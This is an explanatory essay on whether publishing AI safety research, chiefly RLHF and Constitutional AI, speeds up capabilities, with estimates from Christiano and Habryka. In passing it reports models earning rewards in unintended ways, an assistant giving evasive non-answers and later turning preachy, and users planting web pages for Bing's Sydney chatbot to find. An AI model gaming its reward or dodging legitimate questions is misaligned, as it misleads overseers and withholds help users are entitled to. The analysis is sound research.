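# Does publishing AI safety research speed up dangerous capabilities, and how can the effect be estimated?

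## What a capabilities externality is and how publication could cause one

Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to get AI systems to do what people want. It trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Companies then used RLHF to turn language models into chatbots. According to the 2025 post *On closed door AI safety research*, this made those companies profitable and led to more research on making AI powerful.

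AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing harm through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of unintended goals. The part that deals with a system's goals is called alignment. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) introduced the term capabilities externality for an increase in general AI capabilities that is a side effect of safety research. General capabilities are broad abilities, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge, that make a model better at most tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika imagine a researcher trying to improve model A's score on a safety measure, who might produce either model B or model C. Both score higher on safety than A, but B is otherwise as capable as A, while C is more capable overall. C's extra capability is the externality. They do not call it bad in itself, since a more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes but can also do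 more damage. They consider B clearly safer than A, but think it takes further argument to show that C is.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use truthfulness as an example of a safety goal that hides a capability. A model can become more truthful by gaining accuracy (it gets more things right), calibration (its stated confidence matches how often it is right) or honesty (it reports what it internally represents as true). Suppose a model confidently answers a hundred questions and gets sixty right. Its developers could teach it more facts until it gets eighty right, or teach it to admit doubt about the forty it misses. Either way it asserts fewer falsehoods, but only the added facts make it more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty and leave accuracy to others.

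The same reasoning supports differential progress, which means advancing safety more than capabilities. Some safety scores rise simply because models become more capable. For instance, more accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at anomaly detection, which is noticing inputs unlike anything in their training. A new method makes differential progress on anomaly detection only if it raises the score above what the classifier's accuracy would predict, and Hendrycks and Mazeika show that some methods do. They suggest that researchers report both effects and try to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities.

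Faster AI progress matters because it leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), borrows a toy model from Joseph Carlsmith. In it, safety research widens the range of systems that people can handle safely, while frontier research pushes the most capable systems further out. The danger is that these systems move outside the safe range. Much safety research consists of testing and using current models, so if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation before a stronger one replaces it.

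### Doing the research, using it and publishing it

People arguing about externalities often conflate three decisions: whether to do a piece of safety research, whether to use the result in-house, and whether to publish it. A company that discovers how to make its models follow instructions better, and uses the discovery in its own product, gets the commercial benefit whether or not it publishes a paper. The effect of publication is only the additional progress made by competitors, academics and hobbyists who would otherwise have found the result later or not at all.

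Capabilities externalities can arise without publication. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how to divide computing power between safety and other uses. Some of its scenarios include a "capability spillover", in which extra computing power for safety also speeds up capabilities. The spillover's strength in those scenarios, 0.2, is assumed rather than measured, and the spillover comes from doing the research rather than publishing it. Private progress can also be well ahead of public knowledge. According to an Axios report cited in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, are far ahead of the ones the public can use.

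Unpublished results may also spread. *On closed door AI safety research* cites a former OpenAI employee who said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". The effect of publication should therefore be measured against what would have happened without it, which might be a leak or an independent discovery some months later. The counterfactual lag is the time that a publication's readers would have needed to get the result without it. If the lag is short, the publication can have changed little, even if the result is important.

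### Routes from a publication to faster capabilities

A publication could speed up capabilities in at least six ways:

- Another developer adopts a training technique from the paper and gets a more capable model out of it.
- Other researchers reuse the code or data released with the paper and save themselves the work of building their own.
- Developers train their models to do well on a published safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks), and general abilities improve along with the score.
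- The research makes AI products more reliable or more pleasant to use, customers pay more for them, and investors put more money into the next models.
- The paper draws people into the field who go on to work on capabilities, at once or later in their careers.
- The research makes a system look safe enough to release, so a company deploys it sooner and gains revenue and experience from it.

Researchers can check for some of this in advance. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend testing whether a method improves measures that correlate with general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a standard image-recognition test) or scores in Atari video games. These tests would detect a technique that makes models smarter, but not the effects of money, recruitment and earlier deployment, because those come from what people do after reading the paper or using the product.

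A company will hesitate to release a model that gives false answers with great confidence. Research on calibration could remove that obstacle without adding to the model's knowledge or raising its score on a knowledge test, and the extra revenue could pay for a larger successor. Some safety researchers therefore count commercial value as part of the externality. Others reserve the term for direct gains in general ability. They argue that the commercial effect is much smaller than the effect of working on capabilities directly, and that a rule against anything that draws interest to AI would also forbid public warnings about its risks. The narrower definition is measurable, but it excludes the commercial effect, for which RLHF is best known. An estimate of how publication affects the pace of AI therefore has to include commercial effects.

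A company that accepts some level of risk will release a system once the apparent risk falls below that level. Safety research can lower the apparent risk more than the real risk, so it could lead the company to release a system whose real risk is still too high. Hendrycks and Mazeika considered this concern in 2022 and gave it little weight at the time, because many companies had no credible safety effort that could mislead anyone. They advised the field to guard against a false sense of security later.

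Speeding up AI in general is also different from helping a malicious user. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for controlling an AI system's behaviour in fine detail may raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because they serve whoever is in control. It proposes that technical alignment papers briefly assess whether their methods help irresponsible or malicious people. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) also warns of deliberate misuse of alignment methods, but it opposes halting alignment research, arguing that badly aligned systems already hurt people and would do more harm with more autonomy. A censor who uses an alignment method to keep a chatbot off forbidden subjects does not bring more powerful AI closer. A technique that makes training cheaper for everyone may do so without giving criminals any particular help. A paper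 can have either effect or both, and a finding about one is poor evidence about the other.

### What "negligible" can mean

Much of the dispute is about whether the externality is negligible, which can mean at least three things. One is that the effect is small in absolute time, with the paper bringing dangerous capabilities forward by only a few days. A participant in the discussion under Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimated the effect in this way, guessing that a 2 to 5 per cent rise in total AI investment might bring artificial general intelligence forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise covered only a single year's investment. Such figures depend on how fast investment was growing anyway and how quickly the returns to extra money diminish, so they indicate only the order of magnitude that people have in mind.

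"Negligible" can also mean a small share of total progress, which can still add up to a noticeable amount of time. If safety research makes the whole field move 1 per cent faster, then after one year the field is less than four days ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and after ten years it is more than a month ahead. People who expect a small share usually rely on the headcount argument, that there are too few safety researchers for their side effects to advance capabilities much.

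The remaining meaning is that the harm is small compared with the benefit to safety. If a paper brings dangerous capabilities forward by two days but saves other safety researchers three weeks of work, publishing it is worthwhile unless losing a day does more harm than about ten days of safety research does good. It could, because everyone preparing for advanced AI loses that day, including lawmakers and security engineers. By this standard, a paper with a visible effect on capabilities may be well worth publishing, but one that does nothing for safety fails the test even if it brings dangerous capabilities forward by only an hour.

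### The case for silence and the case against it

*Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (Tamsin Leake, 2024) takes the most restrictive position. Leake holds that practically any idea about AI may be an exfohazard, a piece of information that does harm once other people have it, and that researchers should share such ideas only in private, with alignment researchers they trust. Leake argues that building an aligned superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) is harder than building just any superintelligence, and that many more people, with far more money, are working on the easier task. A published idea will mostly reach them. Alignment also needs more work that must be done in sequence, so it suffers more from lost time. Leake therefore judges a publication by whether it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, and concludes that it almost never does.

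Leake argues against repeating even ideas that are already public, because repetition draws more attention to them, and an idea that is 85 per cent of the way to being widely known need not be pushed to 87. Leake also rejects the defence that the effect is small, since the overall risk is made up of many small contributions. Leake concedes that alignment research would be harder without open discussion, but argues that it would still be possible and that the present habit of open publication is worse.

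Many safety researchers think that most safety publications have no measurable effect on capabilities. They point out that useful capabilities ideas are hard to find and that good ones are even harder to recognise. Developers already have more proposals than they can test. They lack knowledge of which ones work at scale, and few safety papers contain the experiments needed to find out. Outsiders who know little about the work inside leading companies can easily overestimate how novel an insight is. Secrecy also does definite harm, because safety researchers repeat one another's work and lose the criticism that would have caught their errors.

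Another argument for worrying less about advancing capabilities is that someone else would soon have done the same work. The project proposal *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* reports some consensus that safety researchers in mainstream machine learning need not worry much about this, and says the best reason is that another group would probably get there within about six months. Its author mostly agreed, having passed up ambitious projects because of this worry and seen someone else always carry them out soon afterwards. But the author knew of no thorough attempt to evaluate the question, and suspected that researchers who wanted to continue their work had a motive not to examine it closely. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, rejects the argument outright and says that doing the work first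 is much more harmful than it appears.

Both positions are stronger than their arguments support. Leake treats the direction of the effect as decisive and its size as nearly irrelevant, but judging whether a paper helps alignment more than capabilities requires some idea of how much it helps each. The much larger number of readers on the capabilities side does not settle this, because most of them may have no use for the paper. The opposing view is more plausible for the typical publication, which probably changes nothing at any frontier developer, than for all publications together. Influence in research is very uneven, and a thousand papers without effect would not offset one that gave the whole industry a better training method. Six months is also a long time in such a fast-moving field, although getting one result six months early does not bring everything else forward by six months.

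### Pretraining and post-training

Several of the disputed cases concern how developers train language models, which they do in two stages. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers used to calculate how likely each word or piece of a word is to come next in a text. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous quantity of text from web pages, books and computer code. At each point the network predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. After trillions of predictions, the network has picked up grammar, facts, programming and some ability to reason, because all of these help to predict text. The network continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add five more questions, since web pages also contain lists of questions.

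Post-training turns this network into something people can use. Developers commonly first train it on a much smaller set of good responses to requests. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which, as Business Today explains, a model improves through repeated attempts and rewards for completing tasks. The reward can come from human ratings, as in RLHF, from another model's judgement, or from an automatic check such as whether a program runs. A known weakness of this method is that as models become more capable, they can also get better at earning the reward in ways developers did not intend.

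Many alignment techniques work on this second stage, as does much of the effort to turn models into commercial products. Training a model to follow safety instructions can also make it follow customers' instructions. Some of the improvement comes from drawing out abilities the network acquired in pretraining, and some is new ability. How much is new matters for the definition above, because drawing out existing abilities may make a product much more valuable while adding little to what the network could already do.

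## Reinforcement learning from human feedback, from 2017 to ChatGPT

RLHF is a post-training method that began as alignment research and became a standard part of making commercial language models. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that companies have reasons to use it even if they aren't worried about catastrophe, because it makes models more helpful and less likely to insult customers. OpenAI published several of the main steps in the method's development, so outsiders can trace that history and debate how RLHF affected the pace of AI progress.

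### How the method works

RLHF is useful where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot define it. For example, most readers can pick the better of two summaries even though nobody has a formula for a summary's quality. RLHF turns such choices into a score that a training algorithm can use.

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses that people have written. The model then produces several responses to each new request, and paid raters choose the ones they prefer. Raters compare responses because they find it hard to score each one separately in a consistent way.

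The developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that takes a request x and a response y and produces a single number, r(x, y). They assume that a rater's choice between responses A and B depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being the rater's choice. A lead of two points raises the chance to about 88 per cent. For each comparison, the training algorithm calculates a loss from the scores of the response the rater preferred and the one the rater rejected:

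loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

It then adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss. If the reward model scored the preferred response two points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it scored the rejected response two points higher, the loss is about 2.13, so confident mistakes lead to the largest corrections.

In the last step, the language model responds to many more requests, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. No person has to read them. But the reward model only approximates the raters' preferences, and it is unreliable on text unlike anything they saw. With enough training, the language model can drift towards odd text that scores well and that people dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

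R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives the response, π₀(y|x) is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become ten times as likely as at the start loses 2.3β points. The average of the log term over the model's responses is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

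### From video games to GPT-3

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the method on Atari video games and simulated robots. The group came from OpenAI and DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. Raters watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the one that better matched a short description of the task. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback, although it was unclear how to write a reward formula for that task. The motive was partly safety, because a formula that only roughly captures what people want often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the people. Learning from human ratings was already an established idea, and Christiano and colleagues cite more than a dozen earlier papers. They describe their contribution as making it work with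 deep neural networks on much harder tasks.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI extended the method to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. With 5,000 comparisons they trained it to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and raters preferred the results to the original model's 86 per cent of the time. Summarising went less well, and after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some raters used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate.

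A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained larger models and worked much more closely with the raters. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. Among the 6.7-billion-parameter models, the one trained with human feedback wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of its advantage over imitation.

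OpenAI then applied RLHF to whatever its customers asked its models to do. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample responses and ranked between four and nine model responses at a time. The data sets were small, with about 13,000 prompts for the imitation stage and 33,000 for the reward model. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

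Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a quadrillion calculations per second.) Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing in the alignment of existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, a conclusion that a company interested only in profit could also have reached.

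The raters judged how well each model did what customers asked, and GPT-3 often did something else, so the result does not show a hundredfold gain in capability. On several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, RLHF at first made the model worse. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference training as largely a matter of style, with a smaller gain in capabilities. InstructGPT's capabilities externality was small under the narrow definition, which counts only general ability, but it could be very large if commercial value is included.

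OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and described it in the launch post as a sibling of InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022). According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, OpenAI trained it with the same methods as InstructGPT and added conversations in which trainers wrote both the user's part and the assistant's. The underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training in early 2022.

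### Paul Christiano's defence of the work

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, led the team behind the 2020 one and left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to work on theory. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, he defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers had to get the simple method working before they could study how it fails. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in the harder problem of what to do when people can no longer judge a system's behaviour. Several proposed solutions to that problem also reuse parts of RLHF. One is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.

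On the harm, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that imitation worked nearly as well and that cruder fixes could deal with many obvious faults. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought it increasingly certain that someone else would have developed it by then. He also made the headcount argument, and said that RLHF does not seem to increase the abilities most relevant to catastrophe, but speeds up AI indirectly by making systems more useful.

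In the discussion under the post, he said the most compelling objection was that most of the work meant to build on RLHF did not succeed with GPT-3 and began to succeed only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on much smaller models, and was wrong about the size by a factor of about a hundred. Safety researchers could therefore have spent those years on something else and let others develop RLHF. This is a serious concession, because the main benefit he claimed for early RLHF was an early start on the work that would build on it.

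Long after publishing the post, Christiano added a footnote estimating the effect of his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought it had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days, though he called both figures wild guesses. The two are consistent, since 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of four years is about three to six days. He thought his work put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. The estimates cover his own contribution, including language-model training that was not RLHF, and leave out much of what others later did with the method.

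### Christiano and Habryka on the investment that followed ChatGPT

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments under the post. ChatGPT had just become a worldwide success, and Habryka attributed most of that success to RLHF, which he thought was nearly all that distinguished ChatGPT from GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's valuation and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft.

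Christiano found the $10 billion figure implausible, so Habryka explained how he had arrived at it. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, including spending inside large technology companies. He thought this total might vary by about half from one year to another, and that around half of the variation depended on which products succeeded. On these estimates, the success of products accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's share would have to be 8 to 20 per cent of that to reach $10 billion, which Habryka found reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

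After seeing how broadly Habryka defined AI investment, Christiano said he would probably accept the $10 billion figure, which was 2 to 5 per cent of the total. He converted this into the one to two weeks mentioned earlier. Allowing for everything else, he guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought AI development forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, which he described as a good bit higher than Christiano's guess but not enormously far from it.

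The $200 billion to $500 billion figure was itself doubtful. Another participant calculated that if four large technology companies had each spent $50 billion on AI in 2023, each could have paid for about 55,000 people, out of a workforce of 100,000 to 200,000. That participant guessed that the major companies together spent $50 billion. A smaller total would make an extra $10 billion harder to believe, but if the extra money were real, it would be a larger share of all AI investment and would shift the timeline more.

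### Where the gap comes from

The two men ended up close on the amount of money, so most of the gap between their estimates comes from what they thought the money would do. A typical dollar of AI investment goes into applications, but Habryka expected much of this money to go directly into building artificial general intelligence. He therefore multiplied its effect by roughly three to five. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's one to two weeks gives three to ten weeks, which accounts for much of the difference. Habryka also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies, and to the further investment that the first $10 billion would attract. He offered no data for the multiplier. It rests on an older guess that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up progress a tenth as much as a dollar spent on research towards general AI, and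 he said he was hugely uncertain about that guess.

They also disagreed about how much would have happened anyway. Christiano thought ChatGPT became famous because the public had not realised how good language models already were. He thought people would have found out soon, at the latest when OpenAI released GPT-4, so he preferred to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward and by how long. If investors would have begun spending an extra $10 billion a year four months later without ChatGPT, its release added only about $3.3 billion in total. Habryka replied that GPT-3 had been available for a long time and no other company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI. Christiano answered that John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good regardless.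 Habryka doubted this, saying that Schulman cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling AI.

A critic later argued to Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work had achieved nothing for safety either. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that most science and engineering has its effect this way. He had also argued that because his team worked on RLHF before it was a big deal commercially, safety research gained years, while companies gained only the difference between OpenAI's work and what they would have done themselves once RLHF became profitable. That argument holds if companies would have moved quickly, but Habryka's observation about the missing pipelines suggests that they might not have.

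Habryka and Christiano disagree more about the effect of RLHF than about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which by his figures is at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations, which would mean that hardly any of the one to four weeks he estimated came from RLHF.

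InstructGPT provides the best direct evidence on this point. Raters preferred it to a model of the same size trained only by imitation about 73 per cent of the time. This is a clear advantage, but the figure does not show how much better the preferred responses were or whether ordinary users would have cared. Participants also compared two later OpenAI models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* reports that text-davinci-002 learned from human-written responses and highly scored model responses, while text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, used full RLHF. Christiano considered the difference in quality real but modest. One user noticed a leap from the original GPT-3 to 002 and a less obvious gain from 002 to 003. Another had found 002 unimpressive in small Turing tests and ChatGPT much better at conversation. The comparison is imperfect because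 OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. Since somebody also had to score the responses that 002 learned from, the comparison shows what full RLHF adds to a simpler use of human judgement, but very little about what would have happened without human feedback.

Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and under the name Sydney it became notorious for hostile replies. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, by the next best method available. Habryka took this as evidence that RLHF made the difference between a product that a company could sell and one it could not. But Gwern also thought that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. One participant agreed, noting that Sydney repeated itself in a way that neither OpenAI's text-davinci-002 nor Google's LaMDA did, although both of those models were trained without RLHF. Sydney also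 searched the web, and users deliberately planted pages for it to find. An unconfirmed guess about one poorly made product cannot support Habryka's conclusion, but it lends some weight to a narrower idea from the same discussion, that RLHF improves good responses modestly and prevents bad ones more effectively. If companies decide whether to release a model based on its worst responses, average quality understates the commercial value of RLHF.

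### Slower now, faster later

Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would have gained less time than it seems. Without it, people would have underestimated AI for longer, so progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt when they discovered their mistake. Such unused potential is called an overhang. He applied the same reasoning to money, arguing that if companies spend less now, they can increase their spending faster later because they start from a lower level. He would rather see training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion. He also expected most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to being dangerous, so he valued time at that stage more than in 2018. He thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of a slowdown.

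ChatGPT gives the premise some support. Its underlying model had existed for months, and developers could already use related models through OpenAI's programming interface, yet the launch still surprised most people. But the delay is wasted only if later progress also speeds up enough to recover the lost time. Suppose that avoiding RLHF delays the investment boom by ten weeks, and that progress then runs 20 per cent faster than it otherwise would. The field would recover five of the ten weeks after 25 weeks, and all ten after 50.

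How long the faster progress lasts depends on what limits it. Developers can quickly apply a known training method to an existing model, so an overhang in training methods could disappear within months. Data centres and chip factories take years to build, so companies that start later will probably finish later. The argument is therefore strongest for training and product design, and weakest for hardware, which depends on the investment that Habryka was mostly worried about.

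A partly successful delay could still be bad for safety overall. In the example, people gain ten weeks before the boom. If the field then makes up only five of those weeks, people lose five weeks after the boom. The delay helps only if a week after the boom is less than twice as useful for safety as a week before it. Christiano would probably doubt that this condition holds, since he thought very little work to reduce AI risk was being done per week in 2018. Somebody who expects the early weeks to be useful for building institutions or passing laws could think it does.

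The overhang argument is in some tension with Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF. If imitation does work that well, a world without RLHF would have had almost the same chatbots, and hardly any overhang could have built up. If RLHF adds a great deal, the overhang could have been large, but the acceleration was large too. The argument therefore adds to Christiano's defence only if RLHF matters more than he thinks.

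Catching up later would not undo every effect of the race either. Habryka worried that Google and Microsoft had begun competing to build general AI and that this would make regulation harder to pass. Another participant expected regulation to become easier to pass, because large companies often support rules that burden their smaller rivals, and sudden advances can frighten the public into demanding regulation.

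### What publication gave other developers

None of these estimates isolates the effect of publication, including what other developers gained from the papers. The estimates of 1 to 4 weeks and 8 to 16 weeks are for the release of a product, and Christiano's estimate of a few days is for his research. OpenAI developed RLHF for language models itself and had its own raters, customer requests and trained models, so it could have launched ChatGPT without publishing any papers on the method.

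OpenAI released a fair amount of what a competitor needed to reproduce its work. Ziegler and colleagues published code, small fine-tuned models and some of their raters' choices. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of summaries and code for running their smaller model. Ouyang and colleagues described the whole procedure for InstructGPT, including the equations and the sizes of the data sets. A competitor still had to hire raters, collect realistic requests and find settings that worked for its own models.

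*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) states that all the leading laboratories use RLHF, and quotes Google as saying that it used the technique to improve its chatbot Bard. But publication probably saved DeepMind and Anthropic little time, because they employed people who had helped to invent the method. Three authors of the 2017 paper worked at DeepMind, and Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's language-model team for this work, later moved there. Dario Amodei, an author of the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers, later co-founded Anthropic.

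Developers without such connections were slow to follow. According to Lambert, many companies doubted in 2023 that they needed RLHF, and people often said that instruction tuning, a form of imitation, was enough. Groups that release their models openly often could not afford the data, which cost $100,000 to $1 million. In May 2023 researchers published a simpler alternative, direct preference optimisation, which solves the same mathematical problem without a separate reward model. The first influential models to use it appeared only that autumn, about a year and a half after the InstructGPT paper.

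This slow uptake suggests that the papers alone did little to speed up competitors before ChatGPT. Habryka used the lack of other RLHF pipelines to argue that rivals would not have invented the method soon, but that lack is equally good evidence that they were not copying it from the published papers. After ChatGPT, competitors had a reason to copy the method and could use the papers to do so. Without the papers, they would have had to rely on hired staff, rumours and their own experiments.

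They would also have had other published work to draw on. Ziegler and colleagues report that Böhm and co-workers were also training a summarisation model on human evaluations in 2019. The penalty for drifting from the starting model also came from earlier research. For a well-funded company that had already seen ChatGPT, the counterfactual lag was therefore probably months, not years. It may have been longer for academics and open groups, which had less money and fewer former OpenAI employees, but those groups were also further from the frontier.

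RLHF could have had a larger effect than any of these by leading to newer kinds of reinforcement learning, which train models on mathematics or programming problems and use a program to check the results. Lambert expects people to see RLHF as the bridge to these methods, which improve reasoning itself and build on RLHF's tools and ideas. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 147,000 hours of processor time on this stage for its R1 model, compared with 2.8 million on pretraining, and Lambert reports that developers have greatly increased the scale of such training since. If the RLHF papers brought this training forward, they contributed to general capabilities in a way that neither Christiano's nor Habryka's figures include. But the basic idea is older than those papers, since Ziegler and colleagues cite work from 2015 onwards that used reinforcement learning to raise automatic scores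 for translation and summaries. RLHF added practical experience with large language models, and much of that experience stayed inside the companies that had it.

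## AI feedback and process supervision, two alignment methods that other developers tried

RLHF relies on human raters, who are expensive and cannot always tell whether a long chain of reasoning is correct. In the year or so after InstructGPT, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an alignment method that addressed one of these problems. Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses AI feedback, which replaces human ratings with a model's judgements. OpenAI used process supervision, which rewards each correct step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. DeepSeek tried both methods, adopted AI feedback and gave up on process supervision, and its researchers wrote publicly about both.

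### How Constitutional AI works

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out in *Constitutional AI* to train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests without asking people to label any response as harmful. Anthropic's previous assistant had learned to dodge sensitive subjects because human raters had rewarded evasive answers. To correct this with RLHF, the company would have had to collect new ratings. Constitutional AI replaces those ratings with a written list of principles, the constitution, which developers can edit. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and admit they chose them ad hoc.

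Training begins with a model trained by RLHF only to be helpful, so it complies with dangerous requests. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to point out what is harmful in its answer, based on a randomly chosen principle, and it writes that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When told to rewrite the answer, it advises against the break-in. Bai and colleagues put about 183,000 prompts, more than three quarters of them written by a language model, through four rounds of critique and revision. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it stayed useful.

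The critiques often contained inaccurate or exaggerated objections, and large models did about as well when the researchers told them to rewrite the answer without a critique.

In the next stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers, A and B, to each prompt. A feedback model receives the conversation, both answers and one principle, such as an instruction to pick the less harmful answer, and has to reply with one of the two letters. The researchers record how probable the feedback model makes each letter. A's share of the total, p, becomes the label for training the reward model:

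loss = −p log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) − (1 − p) log σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A))

With p = 1, this is the RLHF loss given earlier, which keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens. With p = 0.7, the loss is lowest when A scores about 0.85 points higher than B, and a wider gap increases it. Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When they let the feedback model reason in writing before it chose, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and they got the best results by limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6.

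The remaining steps are ordinary RLHF. The reward model was trained on the 183,000 AI-generated comparisons for harmlessness and 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness.

Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than Anthropic's RLHF models at the same level of helpfulness, and it almost never gave evasive answers. But the comparison somewhat favoured the new model, because Anthropic had told these crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the raters whose labels were used to train the RLHF models had no such instruction. Too much training also made the new model preachy and led it to add stock reassurances to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

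### What Anthropic's paper gave its competitors

Anthropic released the principles, prompts and sample responses, so a competitor could copy the procedure closely. Other developers could already have worked out much of it themselves. Bai and colleagues point out that the reward in RLHF already comes from a model, so having a model replace the raters as well was a small change. Glaese and co-workers at DeepMind had also published rules for a chatbot's behaviour earlier in 2022, which Bai and colleagues say were designed more carefully than Anthropic's principles.

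The main news was that the method worked and which models it worked for. Larger language models were better at picking the preferable answer from 438 pairs, many of them hard to tell apart. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human choices. Developers without such a model could do little with the method in 2022, and a developer that had one could have made the same discovery by asking it to compare a few hundred answers.

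Constitutional AI adds little to general capabilities directly, since it mostly teaches a model how to refuse. Its side effect on capabilities is commercial, because companies save part of the cost of human preference data and get a chatbot that customers find less irritating.

### DeepSeek's use of AI feedback

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published two years after Anthropic's paper, describes using "the constitutional AI approach". DeepSeek used fixed rules wherever it could, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running a program against test cases. For open-ended questions, V3's own votes on the responses served as feedback.

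Voting improved V3's score on RewardBench, which tests how well a model can pick the better of two responses. V3 scored 87.0 with a single judgement and 89.6 with a majority vote over six judgements. With a single judgement each, the best version of GPT-4o scored 86.7 and the best version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.7. DeepSeek therefore had a judge about as good as any on the market, which it could run on its own machines.

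DeepSeek also changed the method's purpose from reducing harm to improving the model's general quality. Anthropic had used AI feedback for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness. DeepSeek's researchers reported a significant improvement in subjective evaluations but gave no figure, and they described the approach as a way for language models to improve themselves.

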